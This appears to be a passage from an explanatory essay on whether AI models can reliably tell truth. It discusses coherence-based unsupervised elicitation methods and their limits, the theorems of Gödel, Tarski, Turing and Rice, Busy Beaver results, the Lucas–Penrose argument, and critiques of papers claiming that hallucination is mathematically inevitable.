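To calculate mutual predictability, the program hides one label at a time, gives the model all the other claims with their labels, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden labels. The constant α sets the balance between this sum and the penalty for contradictions. The penalty is meant to stop the program from labelling every claim "true", which would also make the labels predictable.

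The search starts by randomly labeling a few claims, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and early on it sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model on ICM's labels, and it judged TruthfulQA answers with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the accuracies were 77.0% and 78.1%. They also used ICM to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

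Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that a model can improve with no new information because the information was already there from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together, and show that ICM and several similar methods maximise this quantity or something close to it. They prove that, among methods of a certain type, favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the correct labels. This fits Lewis's view, because coherence strengthens credibility that the model already has but cannot create any. If the pretraining text is systematically wrong about a subject, the model's probabilities will match the truth poorly there, and the guarantee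 will be weaker.

To show this dependence, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in pretraining links a poem's quality to the sun, so no amount of agreement among the labels could reveal the rule.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of the method mattered. They measured how far simpler procedures closed the gap between an untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy after seeing many correctly labelled examples. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of this gap, depending on the dataset, presumably because the examples made the task clear. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83% to 100%. So the high scores don't require an elaborate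 search for coherence, although repeated prediction may indirectly increase mutual support among the predictions. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly 10 points, while accuracy with their unsupervised methods rose less or not at all.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. And they found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information. Its rule for contradictions used the correct labels and forced all the false answers to a question to share a label, so a model that recognised one of them as false automatically got the rest right. The leak probably inflated the 90.9% score but can't explain most of it, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

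A more serious problem is that truth may not be the most noticeable pattern in a set of claims. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features could satisfy an earlier method's consistency test. Mutual predictability was meant to fix this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including one related to ICM that needs less compute, on political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Although the question in the prompt was whether each statement was true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Labels meaning "left-wing" and "right-wing" are just as coherent as labels meaning "true" and "false", and they were easier for the model to predict.

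Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors and adding training on easy questions with known answers. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* similarly found that a method for maximising consistency improved only one or a few of the aspects of truth-seeking that the paper measured.

### Is the truth a connected web?

Some people expect coherence to become a better guide to truth as models grow. In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that language models have a bias towards truth. Textbooks, maps, novels and passing remarks all agree that London is a capital, so a model can learn this fact and use it to weigh others. On this view, models tend to settle on what is true because falsehoods fit badly with everything else. In the terms of *Truthful AI*, that would make them truthful rather than honest.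 Part of Kelly's evidence is that Claude describes correct answers as feeling more complete and coherent, but this is weak evidence because the description could itself come from the training text.

Kelly also writes that "the gradient in this system is consensus", and a consensus can be coherent and wrong. For centuries, astronomers in Europe agreed that the sun went round the earth, and their tables, textbooks and physics supported each other. A moving earth would have fit poorly with what a model learned from their libraries. New evidence, such as Galileo's observation that Venus has a full set of phases, undermined the old system. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a pretrained model might learn its text most efficiently from an inaccurate picture of the world, if that picture is simpler.

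*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives a more careful version of the optimistic argument. It begins with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "all the true things are connected in the world" while lies don't fit in. Queloz calls truth in a domain systematic if the truths there are consistent and support each other, so that a person could infer some of them from the rest. For example, if a three-by-three grid contains a single cross, and the cross is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, it follows that the cross is not in the right-hand column. In a systematic domain, a model could in principle use such inferences to fill gaps and correct some errors in its training text.

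Queloz also argues that a detective fooled by colluding witnesses may still catch their coherent lies, because the lies are likely to conflict eventually with something the detective has firmly established. But this works only if the detective can establish some facts without relying on the witnesses. Seeking coherence can also spread error, since a model that starts from one falsehood may adjust many true statements to fit it. Queloz thinks current training encourages consistency within an answer far more than it encourages checking answers against everything else the model has learned.

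Domains differ in how closely their facts are connected. Mathematics is the most favourable, and a method called logical induction uses proofs as they appear to make a program's probabilities for other mathematical statements more coherent. Geographical facts are also connected. For example, if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague must be east of Paris. But many plain facts, such as a stranger's birthday, have few connections to other facts, so coherence can't help a model find them.

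Ethics and politics may be different again. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, which often conflict, and no common scale to settle the conflicts. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but conflicting reasons for action may both be real. For example, honesty may be a reason to tell a friend a painful truth and kindness a reason not to, and whoever chooses one may rightly regret the loss of the other. If the pluralists are right, a training method that removed such conflicts to make a model's values consistent would make the model less accurate about those values.

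This conclusion depends on pluralism, which utilitarians and many followers of Kant reject. Queloz's argument requires only that neither "honesty favours telling her" nor "kindness favours not telling her" can be inferred from the other, and that no other truth determines which should prevail. The objection that these claims don't contradict each other, so that even a pluralist's truths are consistent, therefore doesn't undermine it.

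## What did Gödel, Tarski and Turing prove, and does it bind people too?

Better training text, more careful judges and fairer benchmarks could reduce the errors described so far. They would not affect the argument from the limits of proof and computation, which applies to every program regardless of its training. How much that argument proves depends on exactly what the theorems say and on their conditions, which people often leave out.

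### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 finishes, while one that searches for an even number that is also odd runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish on that input.

Suppose that somebody had written such a program, called HALTS. Given the text of a program p and an input x, it always finishes and answers correctly whether p halts on x. Because a program is itself a piece of text, it can be its own input. We could then write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program p and works as follows:

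1. It runs HALTS to find out whether p would halt if given its own text.
2. If the answer is "yes", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "no", CONTRARY stops.

When CONTRARY is given its own text, it loops forever if HALTS answers "yes" and stops if HALTS answers "no". HALTS is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The theorem shows that no program is right in every case, but it doesn't make any particular case unanswerable. For a given program and input, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", so a trivial program that just prints that answer is correct. Krötzsch (2026) makes the same point about equations in *Gödel, Turing und der ganze Rest*. For any particular equation, some program correctly decides whether it has a whole-number solution, though we often don't know which program. The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory.

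### Listing is easier than deciding

Although no program can decide which programs halt, a program can list all those that do. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and prints the name of each program that finishes. Every program that halts eventually appears on the list. But however long we wait, a program's absence from the list doesn't show that it will never halt, because it may still appear later.

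No program can list the programs that never halt. If one could, we could run it alongside a program that lists those that do halt and wait for a given program to turn up on one of the two lists, which would solve the halting problem.

The same difference exists between listing and recognising theorems. In a formal system, a program can check whether a text is a proof, so it can go through all possible texts in order of length and print the conclusion of each one that is a proof. Every theorem eventually appears. But if a sentence isn't a theorem, somebody waiting for it to appear will wait forever without finding out that it isn't one.

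Olszewski (2024), in *The Limits of Computer Science*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A program can list its theorems, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem. This follows from the halting problem. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the steps of the run serve as a proof. If the axioms prove no falsehoods, they never prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever. So a program that could decide which sentences are theorems could also decide which programs halt.

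### Gödel's first theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor refute. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Krötzsch describes the required arithmetic as names for the whole numbers and correct addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison.

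A system that doesn't meet all of Gödel's conditions can be complete. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is complete, and a program can decide whether any sentence in it is true. If we took all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms, that system would also be complete, but no program could check its proofs, because no program could tell which sentences were axioms.

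The theorem applies to programs because numbers can encode text. "Program p halts on input x" becomes the arithmetical claim that some number encodes a complete run of p on x. Suppose a formal system proves only true sentences of this kind and, for every p and x, proves either "p halts on x" or "p never halts on x". We could then find out whether p halts on x by listing the system's theorems until one of the two appeared. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. A system that proves only true sentences of this kind must therefore leave some cases open. In those cases p never halts on x, because if it did, the system could prove it.

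We can also construct an example. Let SEARCH be a program that goes through all the proofs in the system and halts if it finds a proof that SEARCH never halts. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own text.) If SEARCH found such a proof, it would halt. The system could then prove both that SEARCH halts and that it never halts, so the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, SEARCH never halts, and the system cannot prove that it never halts. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a similar proof.

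The system might still falsely prove that SEARCH halts, since a consistent system can prove false sentences. Gödel ruled this out by assuming something slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough if one uses a more complicated sentence.

### Gödel's second theorem

The argument about SEARCH is elementary enough that a system with slightly more arithmetic can carry it out itself. Such a system can therefore prove "if this system is consistent, then SEARCH never halts". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that SEARCH never halts. But a consistent system cannot prove that SEARCH never halts, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

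A stronger system can often prove what a weaker one cannot. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but ZFC, the axioms for sets on which most of modern mathematics rests, proves it easily. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. The proof uses the logic of the proof-checking program Lean and only one assumption, that every statement either holds or doesn't.

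A sentence is therefore unprovable only relative to a particular system. We could add the unprovable sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged system would then have an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's theorems rule out a final system that settles everything, but they don't identify any truth that no system can prove. Moving to a stronger system does require us to trust more axioms. Krötzsch points out that a proof of ZFC's consistency within ZFC would have been little comfort anyway. An inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

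### Tarski's theorem about truth

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly those numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose that some formula, True, did this. Number all the formulas that have a blank for a number, and consider this one:

"The result of putting ___ into the blank of formula number ___ is not True."

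Both gaps take the same number, so this is also a formula with a blank, and it has a number on the list, say 5,000. Putting 5,000 into its gaps gives a sentence about the result of putting 5,000 into formula number 5,000. That result is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true if and only if it is not true. This is the ancient paradox of the liar who says "I am lying", and because it is a contradiction, the formula True cannot exist.

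If we replace "True" with "provable", the contradiction disappears, because a sentence can be true and unprovable. The resulting sentence is essentially Gödel's original example. The language of arithmetic can define provability in a given system but cannot define arithmetic truth, so provability and truth cannot be the same. A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

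Truth in arithmetic is also harder to compute than provability. Olszewski notes that no program can even list the true sentences. Either a sentence or its negation is true, so one of the two would eventually appear on such a list. We could then use the list to decide whether any given sentence is true, and therefore whether any given program halts, which no program can do.

| | Can a program list them all? | Can a program decide every case? |
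|---|---|---|
| Programs that halt | Yes | No |
| Theorems of Peano arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Programs that never halt | No | No |
| True sentences of arithmetic | No | No |

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to a wide range of program behavior. He proved that if a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which is easy to check.

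For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output a falsehood. Given any program p and input x, we can write a program that runs p on x, hides p's output, and then prints "2 + 2 = 5". This program outputs a falsehood if and only if p halts on x, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem. The proof for other properties differs mainly in the last step.

Therefore, nobody can build a program that determines, for every AI system, whether it will ever state a falsehood. But the theorem does not prevent engineers from writing a particular system whose behaviour they can prove.

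### Where the limit starts

None of these theorems shows how complicated a question has to be before their limits apply. The best evidence comes from the Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It uses Turing machines, simple computers that work on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, the machine reads one cell, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and either enters one of its n states or halts. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the most steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, starting from a tape of zeros.

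No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could tell whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. A year later a specialist predicted that nobody ever would. An online collaboration, many of its members amateurs, completed a proof in 2024 and verified it with the proof-checking program Coq. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Since no single method can settle every machine, the collaborators wrote a series of methods that each settled a large family. None of these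 methods worked on the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026, with help from Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026).

The six-state value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound that is a tower of powers, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The number of tens in that tower is a second tower of tens, and the number of tens in the second tower is a tower of eight tens. The main obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. It starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It halts if the odd numbers it has produced ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody has proved that this never happens. BusyBeaverWiki reports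 that fewer than 1,000 six-state machines remained undecided by August 2026.

These machines are hard, but nobody has shown that the usual axioms cannot settle whether they halt. We do know this about some somewhat larger machines. One with 215 states lists all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(215) either, since a proof of that value, together with a run of the machine for that many steps, would prove that the machine never halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, ZF first fails somewhere between 6 and 215 states, and adding the axiom of choice makes no difference.

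The upper figure has fallen quickly, from 7,910 states for the first such machine in May 2016 to 432 in August 2025. Four improvements in October 2026 brought it down to 215, and several of the people responsible used ChatGPT to find smaller machines or Claude to help verify them. The true figure may be much lower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson first conjectured that it was at most 20, and later suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that ZFC might fail at only 7, 8 or 9 states.

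So the standard axioms can't settle some questions about even very short programs. But S(215) is a definite number, and the system Carneiro used to prove ZF consistent can also prove that the 215-state machine never halts. The machine is also unusual, since its designers built it to test the consistency of the axioms. These results give no reason to expect the same difficulty with questions about capitals or birthdays.

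### Do the theorems apply to a language model?

Gödel's theorems don't apply directly to a language model, because it is not a formal system. It has no axioms, and it may assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in the next. An inconsistent formal system isn't incomplete in Gödel's sense, since it can prove every sentence, but for the same reason its proofs don't show that a sentence is true. The theorems would apply if a program checked the model's proofs and passed on only the valid ones, because the model and checker together could then output only theorems of the checker's system.

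Turing's theorem applies to every program, consistent or not, but only when there are infinitely many possible questions. A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of a million tokens at a time, it is about 10 to the power of 5 million. For any finite set of yes-or-no questions, a correct program exists, because a program can be a table of the right answers. Someone could make a table showing which five-state Turing machines halt, for example, although no program can do this for machines of every size.

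We can still use Turing's trick to find a question that a particular model gets wrong. We write a program that has the model predict whether this same program will halt, and then does the opposite. If a description of the program fits into the model's input, any definite answer from the model will be wrong. But another system could easily answer the question by watching what the model does, so the question is decidable even though that one model can't answer it correctly.

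Undecidability matters for a hypothetical model that can take inputs of any length, or write and reread unlimited notes. Such a model could carry out any computation, so it would be subject to all the limits on computation. Real systems, even large data centres, have a fixed amount of memory. A machine with fixed memory must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so in principle we could find out which by waiting. In practice we couldn't, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The unlimited machine is therefore a reasonable idealisation, but in real models a shortage of time or information usually causes errors long before undecidability does.

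### Lucas and Penrose on human minds

If people could escape these limits, a human expert could reach truths that no language model can. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that people can escape them. He reasoned that any machine that works by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, and that the truths of arithmetic it can produce correspond to theorems of that system. Gödel's method yields a sentence that states its own unprovability in the system. Lucas argued that the machine cannot produce this sentence but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true, so the person is not that machine.

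A defender of machines might add the sentence that the machine cannot prove to its program. Lucas replied that this creates a different machine with a different sentence it cannot prove, and that even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences forever has one. He compared the dispute to a game in which the defender must first name a definite machine, and Lucas then names something it cannot do. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded from it that consciousness depends on quantum processes.

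The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already raised the most important objection. Gödel's proof only shows that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To know that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that the machine is consistent. That may be possible for a simple machine, but it is doubtful for one complicated enough to reason like a mathematician. And if we are such machines ourselves, Gödel's second theorem implies that we cannot prove our own consistency.

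According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that one can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic. But any such proof relies on further assumptions that must also be consistent, and it isn't clear how we could step outside ourselves. Lucas also argued that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, rather than "set policies". But people evidently cannot just see whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published a system of axioms in 1893, and nobody noticed that it was contradictory until Bertrand Russell did about eight years later.

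In 1994, Penrose tried to avoid Putnam's objection. He argued that if I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound and that I am a particular machine, I can conclude that the machine is sound and so recognise a truth that it cannot prove, which is a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that, under natural conditions, the assumption that I know my own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine. So the contradiction gives no reason to give up the assumption that I am a machine.

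Paul Benacerraf, another American philosopher, added in 1967 that Lucas must be able to write down the unprovable sentence, which requires a thorough understanding of the program. A person might be a machine whose program is too complicated for any human to understand. In that case people could not find their own unprovable sentence, and Lucas could not win the game. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but he gives no good reason to rule out a program that no human could understand.

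C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth that others can see. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent. If he is consistent, the sentence is true, but he cannot assert it, although everybody else can.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. He believed the first but did not claim to have proved it. His conclusion is much easier to defend than Lucas's argument because it allows that people may be machines with limits of their own.

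If a computer could in principle carry out all human reasoning, Turing's limits bind people too, and they cannot solve the halting problem either. Olszewski argues that whether a computer could do this is still an open question and offers a possible counterexample. Logicians have described a rule that yields all the truths of arithmetic by letting us infer "every number has this property" from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Neither a program nor a person can apply this rule, because it needs infinitely many proofs, and a program can describe it as well as a person can. Olszewski concedes that the argument isn't conclusive. Nobody has shown that people have a general way to settle which programs halt, and neither people nor programs have yet settled whether Antihydra does.

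### Turing on fallible machines

Turing (1950) discussed this objection to machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, more than a decade before Lucas's paper. He accepted that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or fail to answer them, but replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that we often give wrong answers ourselves, so we have little reason to feel superior when a machine makes a mistake. He also called outdoing one machine a "petty triumph", since another machine might have answered correctly.

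Lucas thought this missed the point, which was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. That is a fair reply in a debate about the nature of the mind. But for someone deciding whether to rely on a machine's answers, how often the machine is right matters more than whether it differs from a person in some respect.

Turing told the London Mathematical Society in a lecture on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He added that several theorems establish almost exactly this, but that they set no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if it made no claim to be infallible.

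## Do these limits make false answers inevitable?

Since 2024, several papers have used the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that language models must hallucinate, whatever their design or training. Golo Roden presented the argument to a general audience in a 2026 column for the German technology site heise. The simplest version of the argument is correct. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, so a chatbot that answers "yes" or "no" whenever it is asked if a program halts must get some answers wrong. Imamura (2026) treats this as textbook background in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*.

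That version covers only questions about programs and only chatbots that never abstain. To show that false answers are inevitable more generally, the argument would have to work without those two restrictions.

### A truth built to disagree

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to extend it to questions of every kind. They treat a language model as a program that always finishes and gives one output for each input. A "ground truth function", f, assigns exactly one correct output to each input, and the model is trained on examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has seen, it still gives a wrong output, plausible or not, for at least one input.

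Their first theorem takes any list of models that a program could generate. It shows that there is a computable f with respect to which every model on the list hallucinates. The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which a list of three models and three questions is enough to illustrate:

| | Is Paris in France? | Is 7 prime? | Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | Yes | No |
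| Model B | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Model C | No | Yes | **No** |
| Constructed "truth", f | No | No | Yes |

We build f by going down the diagonal and changing each answer in bold. Model A is then wrong about the first question, Model B about the second and Model C about the third. The same method works for an endless list of models, because f can differ from the tenth model on the tenth question, from the eleventh on the eleventh, and so on.

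By ordinary standards, Model A answered all three questions correctly. It counts as hallucinating only because, under f, Paris is not in France and 9 is prime. The proof doesn't depend on what the questions mean. It shows that some function differs from every model on the list, but not that the function giving the real answers does.

A second theorem shows that f can be chosen so that each model is wrong infinitely often. To do this, f's answer to each question must differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. In the table, f's answer to the third question would have to be something other than "yes" or "no", such as "Tuesday". A third theorem covers any single model, but f then depends on the model. Since f is computable in all three theorems, another program can answer every question "correctly". That program would only have to run the three models above and change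 their answers.

The theorems prove that no training procedure can learn every computable function from examples. But real questions have one set of correct answers, and a model that failed in some imaginary world could still get those right. So the theorems don't show that real models must hallucinate, though Xu and colleagues argue that they do, on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real world. The halting problem provides a better argument because it concerns the real answers.

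Xu and colleagues also say that their third theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. This is right if the outside source changes whenever f does. The proof chooses f after the model is finished, but a model that can look up f's answers will change its own answers to match. The theorem still applies to a model with a fixed database, because the two together are just another program.

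### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, yet a user will see one only about once in a million questions.

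Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that this can happen under very general conditions. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that a single truth function can make every possible language model wrong on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, whatever the truth function, a suitable training method can almost always make the probability of an error as small as we like. This requires three assumptions:

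- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. The proof would also work if the most common answer to each question were acceptable.
- There is enough training data. To say in advance how much is enough, we also need to know something about how long the questions tend to be.

The training method in the proof is rote memorization. The program stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty answer to any other question. With enough examples, it will have stored nearly every question a user is likely to ask.

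The guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the guarantee may require examples of most of them. Suzuki and colleagues also show that every training method needs data on this scale unless we assume something about the structure of language. We can therefore infer little from their theorem about how accurate a real model can become. Real training text also leaves out many facts that people ask about.

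It does refute the step from "infinitely many errors" to "frequent errors". If a chatbot is often wrong, the cause must be its data, its training or the computation available to it, not the diagonal argument. However, the error probability depends on who is asking. Someone looking for errors may easily find ones that ordinary users almost never see.

### An argument from Gödel and the halting problem

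In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the broader claim that every stage of a language model's work, from its training data to the checking of its answers, has some probability of producing a hallucination, and that nothing can reduce that probability to zero.

They begin with a sentence based on Gödel's, in which the model generates the claim that there are true facts beyond those in its training data. If the claim is false, the model's output is false. If it is true, they say, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count unverifiable statements as hallucinations too.

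The sentence is true of any finite collection of text, and we don't need Gödel to see that. If a model produces it, the output is true and counts as a hallucination only because the definition was changed. Facts missing from the data can also follow from facts in it, as new sums follow from the rules of arithmetic. And when a model really has no way to determine a fact, it gives a false answer only if it guesses.

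Their next argument concerns retrieval. They represent finding the right piece of information as a program that should accept only the correct string, and claim that no program can decide whether a given program does this. The proof fails as written because it assumes that deciding whether a program M accepts only a string x would also decide whether M accepts x, but M might accept x along with other strings. We can easily repair the proof by modifying M to reject every string other than x, since the modified program accepts only x exactly when M accepts x.

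Even the repaired proof shows only that no single program can check every possible retrieval program. It doesn't show that every retrieval program makes mistakes. For example, a program that looks up words in a fixed table makes none. Banerjee and colleagues apply the same proof to working out what a user means, and it has the same gap there.

Their central argument has four steps:

1. No program can decide, for every model and input, whether the model will stop writing.
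2. So a model cannot know in advance what it will write.
3. So it can write anything at all.
4. So it can write falsehoods.

The first step is true of an idealized model with unlimited memory, although real chatbots have a maximum output length, so they always stop. The third step fails. A program could run some other program and print "2 + 2 = 4" after each instruction. We may have no way to tell whether it will ever stop, but we know it will never print anything false.

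A language model's final calculation usually gives every token a probability above zero, so a program that draws tokens at random according to these probabilities could in principle produce any text. This is a better reason to think that a model could write anything than Gödel's or Turing's limits, and it is unrelated to them. The probability of a particular falsehood may still be tiny, and it falls to zero if the program always picks the most likely token and that token is right.

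The last argument is that no fact-checker can correct every answer in a finite number of steps, even with a perfect model to compare against. The proof replaces the language model with an arbitrary program that may never produce any output. If the model always finishes, the fact-checker could discard its answer and return the perfect model's answer instead.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with a prompt that asked for a countdown of the words left in the answer, extended backwards for as long as possible. They say the correct response would be infinitely long. The chatbots did not produce it, and no person could either. Their paper therefore gives no reason to expect errors beyond those that follow from the halting problem.

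### How much can a model compute per token?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from a limit that applies to real models. A model of the usual design does a fixed amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length. If the input has N tokens, and d numbers represent each token, the model performs roughly N² × d operations. They measured one small Llama model, which performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

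Computer scientists proved in 1965 that for any time limit of this kind, some problems take longer to solve. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that takes around n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task properly.

Some of their examples don't support this. One is counting the strings of k tokens that we can make from a list of n tokens. Writing out all the strings would take a very long time, but the number of strings is nᵏ. If the list has two tokens, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 tokens, which we can calculate by doubling 1 twenty times.

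Another example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the school method. But the prompt must contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. For two 10-by-10 matrices, the task takes 1,000 multiplications, while N² is at least 40,000 even before we multiply by d. A network that performs enough operations may still multiply the matrices incorrectly, but counting operations doesn't show that it must.

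Their best example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and no language model can compare them all before writing its next token.

Models don't have to answer in one step, however. They perform computation for each token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does at least 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers with a single token. Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. The first is that the basic operation stays the same, but a computer's processor also performs long calculations by repeating simple steps.

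The second reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks, and this limit is real. Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by Apple researchers with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in which reasoning models failed once the puzzle became complex enough. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and writing them out would exceed most models' output limits. A few lines of code can print them, though, so a model that can run programs doesn't have to write the moves itself. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and mention combined systems as a way to reduce the problem.

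They also claim that models cannot check each other's work on hard tasks, because checking is often harder than solving. That may be true of checking that a route is the shortest possible, but checking that a route through 20 cities is under 1,000 kilometres only requires adding up 20 distances. Xu and colleagues list a similar task, deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total, as prone to hallucination. As far as anyone knows, finding such numbers can take a very long time, but checking a proposed selection only requires adding it up. A system can therefore attempt a hard problem, state an answer only if it passes a check, and otherwise report that it found none.

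### An impossibility theorem that is not about falsehood

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit inside the network. Karpowicz models answering as an auction in which parts of the network, each with some knowledge, compete to influence the output. Ideally, the process would report the parts' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant part contributing, and give the best answer their knowledge supports. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can do all four when the parts contest a fact that they all hold.

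A second version of the theorem, for parts that output probabilities, shows what "added confidence" means. Suppose one part gave the token that actually came next a probability of 90% and another gave it 10%. Their separate losses, calculated as in pretraining, are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gives the token 50% and has a loss of 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.51 as confidence added by combining the parts. The difference would be zero if both parts had given the token 50%.

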